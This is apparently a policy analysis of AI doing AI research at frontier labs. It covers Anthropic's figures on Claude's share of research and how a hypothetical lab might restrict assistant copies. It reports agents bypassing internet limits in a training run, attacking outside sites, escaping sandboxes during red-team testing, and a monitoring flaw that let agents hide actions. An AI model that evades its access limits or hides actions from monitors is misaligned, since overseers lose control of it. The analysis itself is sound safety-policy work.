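In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing figures on how much of its AI research Claude does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic produced the figures itself and plans to let outside evaluators check them.

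The first measure uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the "collaborates" level, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At the next level, "leads", it can do most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated on or led more than 90%, and it was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

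Anthropic relied on Claude to produce these ratings. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. If Claude misjudges how much it contributes, the index will be wrong in the same direction.

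The index also doesn't measure whether Claude leads as large a share of safety research as of capabilities research. If safety made up 5% of the tasks, an overall figure of 26% could mean that Claude led none of the safety work and 27% of the rest, or all of the safety work and 22% of the rest. Pistillo and colleagues criticise overall figures for a related reason, which is that they can hide a line of research in which AI already leads every task. They want companies to report the level for each kind of task.

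Anthropic separates safety from capabilities in its figures on computing power. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research during a sample week in July, and about 12% of the computing power for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities work when it served both purposes equally.

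The higher share for AI's own research might mean that Anthropic's safety researchers delegate more to Claude than their colleagues do. Or it might only mean that people still direct the largest training runs, which use a lot of computing power and count as capabilities work. Neither percentage shows how fast the research is going. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, so the percentages don't measure Anthropic's total effort on safety. This is consistent with Greenblatt and Stastny's expectation that safety work depends more on thinking.

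OpenAI's figures don't help with the comparison either. Pistillo and colleagues report that by November 2026 its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every workday of human effort. The ratio shows how busy the agents are, but its connection to progress is uncertain. OpenAI also publishes how often its agents succeed at different kinds of research task, but not how independently they work.

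The best outside evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In November 2026, it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October. According to Pistillo and colleagues, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its internal AI systems were probably contributing. This is evidence that capabilities work has sped up, but there is no matching estimate for safety work. METR had planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic gave to safety, but that check was dropped partway through the assessment, and the published version leaves out most of the decisive evidence.

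## Other ways to divide restricted and unrestricted copies

Besides restricting only the safety team's copies or restricting none, Larkmoor could restrict every copy, only the public's copies or only the capabilities team's copies, or it could set limits separately for each task. The table applies the running example to the arrangements that give everyone on a team the same kind of copy. Each speed is a team's speed relative to people working alone, and the last column assumes that safety is 5% of Larkmoor's research.

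| Copies that Larkmoor restricts | Speed of safety work | Speed of capabilities work | Research output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every copy | 1.82 | 1.82 | 49% |
| The alignment team's only | 1.82 | 3.57 | 2.5% |
| The public's only, with full access for both teams | 3.57 | 3.57 | None |
| The capabilities team's only | 3.57 | 1.82 | 47% |

Safety work is slower than capabilities work only when Larkmoor restricts the safety team alone, and faster only when it restricts the capabilities team alone. Restricting only the safety team reduces total research output much less, so a manager who judged the two arrangements by total output would wrongly choose it.

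### Restricting every copy

If Larkmoor restricts every copy, both teams lose 49% of their output, customers get a worse product, and Larkmoor's owners lose sales to less restrictive competitors. Because all of them bear the burden, Larkmoor has a strong reason to make the restriction more precise.

The two teams stay level in the table because the example assumes that an unrestricted assistant does 80% of the work on both. If human judgement limits the speed of safety research, restricting every copy helps safety work keep up. In the version of the example where an unrestricted assistant does only 40% of the alignment team's work, safety falls about 24 months behind capabilities over a year if no copies are restricted. If every copy is restricted, the alignment team does 15.5 months' worth of work and the capabilities team does 21.8, so safety falls only about 6 months behind. The alignment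 team gets a little less done than it would without restrictions, but new models arrive much more slowly.

Restricting every copy also keeps knowledge of weapons from customers, who account for most of the risk of misuse. It doesn't affect other companies' models, and Larkmoor would still have to keep any dangerous ability its products depend on, such as programming.

Slowing capabilities work could itself be dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents (quoted in Willison, 2026). He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument counts more against restricting hacking skills than against restricting knowledge of virology, because people protecting a power grid have to find a flaw before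 they can fix it but hardly need to know virology.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI briefly restricted much of its own research in September 2026. On September 20, an agent in one of its training runs got around the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. (Inference means running a model rather than training it.) The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that it had closed the gap and further tested its defences by attacking them.

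OpenAI's statement did not exempt safety work. It specifically included evaluation, which covers many of the tests that safety researchers run. An alignment project that needed one of these models to run code would apparently have had to stop or switch to a less capable model.

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported. Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times'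 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

It is unclear whether these agents ran on the paused models. If they did, OpenAI made at least one exception for safety work in practice. Either way, the testing OpenAI required before restarting depended on agents that could hack, which is the ability Larkmoor would have the best reason to remove from its alignment team's copies.

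The pause had little effect on customers. On September 29, while it was still in force, OpenAI announced the release of an upgraded model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and new agents called Dots, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). A day earlier, the company had held back a more advanced model because its researchers had raised concerns. The pause therefore restricted OpenAI's own research on both safety and capabilities, while the company kept selling and releasing other models.

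In the running example, a team that lost all its assistants for 11 days would do only three days' normal work in that time. The eight lost days are about 2% of a year's output, whereas a safety-only restriction that lasted all year would reduce the alignment team's output by 49%. OpenAI's researchers may have lost less than eight days' work if they could use less capable models as assistants. The pause probably hurt capabilities work more, because nobody could train the newest models, with or without an assistant, and OpenAI abandoned the model that had got online.

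Short pauses could still add up. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) described this pause as OpenAI's second in three months and reported that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again.

### Restricting only the public's copies

Under a public-only restriction, both of Larkmoor's teams work at full speed. The restriction burdens customers, especially those whose harmless requests resemble dangerous ones. Specialists have to prove who they are before they get the full model. Anthropic divided Fable 5 and Mythos 5 this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards for the release of Astra, the first model OpenAI judged able to find and exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

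Kyle O'Brien would build the division into the weights by branching a filtered base model into two versions. The general version would go straight to ordinary post-training and serve more than 99% of users. O'Brien suggests it might be useful up to the level of a first-year doctoral student, which he thinks is enough for those users. The dual-use version would first continue pretraining on the documents the filter had removed, along with other sensitive material. Only users registered in advance, such as biologists, could use it.

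His proposal assumes that a small number of scientists need knowledge of dangerous biology, while the risk of misuse comes from the general public. If so, the developer can avoid most of the trade-off between safety and usefulness. The extra training might also be fairly cheap, since the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 8% and 10% of the documents. If those documents were of average length, training on them once would add roughly a tenth to the cost of pretraining. GRAM would avoid even that cost, if it works in production models.

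Few projects at Larkmoor would slow down, because only the researchers who test for biological danger would need the dual-use version. A customer who got past the general version's refusals would get little dangerous knowledge from it, but could still paste in a paper on the subject.

Outside alignment researchers have no comparable arrangement, because existing trusted access programmes appear to admit only cybersecurity specialists and biologists. A programme for alignment researchers would also have to offer more than fewer refusals. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, examined what outside researchers needed when GPT-4 was among the leading models. They reviewed published research, interviewed researchers and identified five kinds of access:

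- getting answers from a model automatically;
- training it further;
- inspecting its internal workings;
- changing those workings;
- getting background information, such as what data it learned from.

Many tests of a model's behaviour needed only its answers. Research into why a model behaves as it does often required inspecting and changing its internals. An ordinary customer account doesn't allow that, no matter how few requests the model refuses. Some researchers had dropped projects for lack of access, including work on behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems.

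Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a special interface for researchers who are trusted enough and whose projects are relevant enough. It would let these researchers train a model further, and it would keep old versions available so that they could finish a study after a new release. Bucknall and Trager were concerned with models as objects of study, not as research assistants. Automated alignment research needs both, because even an outsider with an excellent assistant needs a model for it to experiment on.

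Restricting only the public copies doesn't protect against what happens inside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were in one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and the agent that got online in September was in a training run. Stricter limits on customers would not have prevented either incident. A thief who got into Larkmoor's computers could also steal the full model, or the dual-use version if Larkmoor had followed O'Brien's plan.

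### Restricting only capabilities work

Larkmoor could instead give the full model to its alignment team and its customers, and restrict the copies that help build the next model. In the earlier example, capabilities research had 60 months of work left at the old pace and alignment research had 72. With only the capabilities team restricted, alignment research would finish after 20.2 months and capabilities research after 33. In that example, this is the only arrangement where alignment research finishes first.

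The advantage shrinks if human judgement limits the alignment team. That team would then do 18.8 months' worth of work in a year, compared with 21.8 for the restricted capabilities team. Safety would still fall behind, but by 3 months a year instead of 24.

Larkmoor's owners would bear most of the burden because their products would improve more slowly, and customers would wait longer for better models. The danger from customers' copies would not change. If the restriction kept the capabilities team's copies from acting on their own, there would be less danger of an AI tampering with the next model, though the alignment team's copies might still have the access to do it.

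Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed something similar while criticising Anthropic's limit on Fable 5, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (2026). The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, not advance. Willison (2026) reproduces a fuller version of the post, in which Howard adds that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. Howard himself doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement and would rather open it to as many people as possible.

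Howard's rule would make it harder for one company to pull far ahead, but companies could still advance the frontier by taking turns. A competitor could use the leader's model to build a better one. The rule would then restrict the competitor and free the former leader, which could use the competitor's model to retake the lead.

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Anthropic 'Fable' saga proves* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier thinks people should assume that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind Anthropic's and that open-source models are less than a year behind.

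Suppose a competitor is three months behind Larkmoor and doesn't restrict its capabilities team. If Larkmoor restricts its own, the competitor catches up in about six months. The competitor can then build the dangerous model after 19.8 months, whereas Larkmoor could have built it after 16.8 months without the restriction. The restriction therefore delays the danger by three months, the length of Larkmoor's lead. With that delay, alignment research finishes about 11 days after the dangerous model becomes possible, instead of 3.4 months after. This helps only if Larkmoor shares its alignment research and the competitor uses it.

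A rule that applied to every company would deal with this objection. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a note its author describes as work in progress, suggests giving an international project a monopoly on very large training runs meant to produce AI that can automate AI research, design chips or create catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep training large models for other purposes. Governments would use grants, prizes and promises to buy to encourage the most helpful kinds, such as AI for forecasting or for negotiating agreements.

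Forethought expects that governments could enforce this because only a handful of companies can afford such large runs. Inspectors could test models at intervals during training or work inside the companies. Companies could still make large profits from other AI if they obeyed, and cheating would risk severe penalties, perhaps including prison for those responsible. The law would not need to define every forbidden ability exactly, just as laws against financial fraud don't describe every possible fraud. One reader replied that it would be difficult to define clearly which AI can do AI research.

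Larkmoor's capabilities-only restriction would limit which team can use certain abilities, while Forethought's rule would limit which abilities a company's models can have. Alignment assistants also have to train and test models, so Forethought's rule could slow safety work as well as capabilities work unless the international project lent its own models to alignment researchers.

Larkmoor could avoid that problem by restricting teams instead of models, but then it would have to decide which work belongs to which team. Its alignment researchers might develop another method that, like RLHF, also makes models more useful. The capabilities team would have a strong incentive to describe its projects as alignment research, because the projects would then go almost twice as fast.

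### Deciding task by task

A task-by-task restriction would apply the principle of least privilege to each project. Each copy would start with few permissions and few sensitive abilities, and Larkmoor would add more only when a project needed them. For example, a copy testing the company's monitoring might need to be able to hack. The same rule would apply to the capabilities team, whose copies seldom need knowledge of viruses. Both teams would work at close to full speed, so the restriction would not make safety research fall behind. Bucknall and Trager's findings support this approach, because the access researchers needed varied greatly between fields.

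OpenAI did something close to this after the attack on Hugging Face. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each research job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some jobs restarted under the new controls, while others needed changes first. The strictest requirements applied to work on Astra and anything related to cybersecurity.

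As of August 18, OpenAI had yet to move many jobs that used Astra to more secure computers, and it was moving safety and alignment work first. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, also reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI therefore lifted the restrictions on safety work first, which is the opposite of restricting only safety work.

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone took about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between jobs. If Larkmoor had to take that computing power from its assistants, they might work 8.3 times as fast as people instead of 10 times. Each team would then work 3.38 times as fast as people alone, about 5% slower than before. Closely monitoring every copy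 would reduce the alignment team's output by about a ninth as much as the safety-only restriction does in the running example.

Waiting for permission would also take time. A project that would take people a year takes about 102 days with an unrestricted assistant and 201 with a restricted one. A researcher who needed a sensitive ability would therefore finish sooner by applying for it, unless approval took more than about 14 weeks. Most projects would not need one, so the average delay would be much shorter. Larkmoor would also have to pay reviewers, and if they worked for the capabilities team, they might be slow to approve a test that could delay their own release.

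The remaining danger would be concentrated in a few copies. A copy that tests the monitoring, for example, has to be good at hacking and work close to the systems that keep other copies under control. Larkmoor could watch those few copies much more closely than thousands. But reviewers might approve too many requests, until most copies had most of the abilities.

Permissions work only if Larkmoor can enforce them. In September, OpenAI's agent got onto the live internet even though it was supposed to have no access. The Straits Times reported that, in a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.
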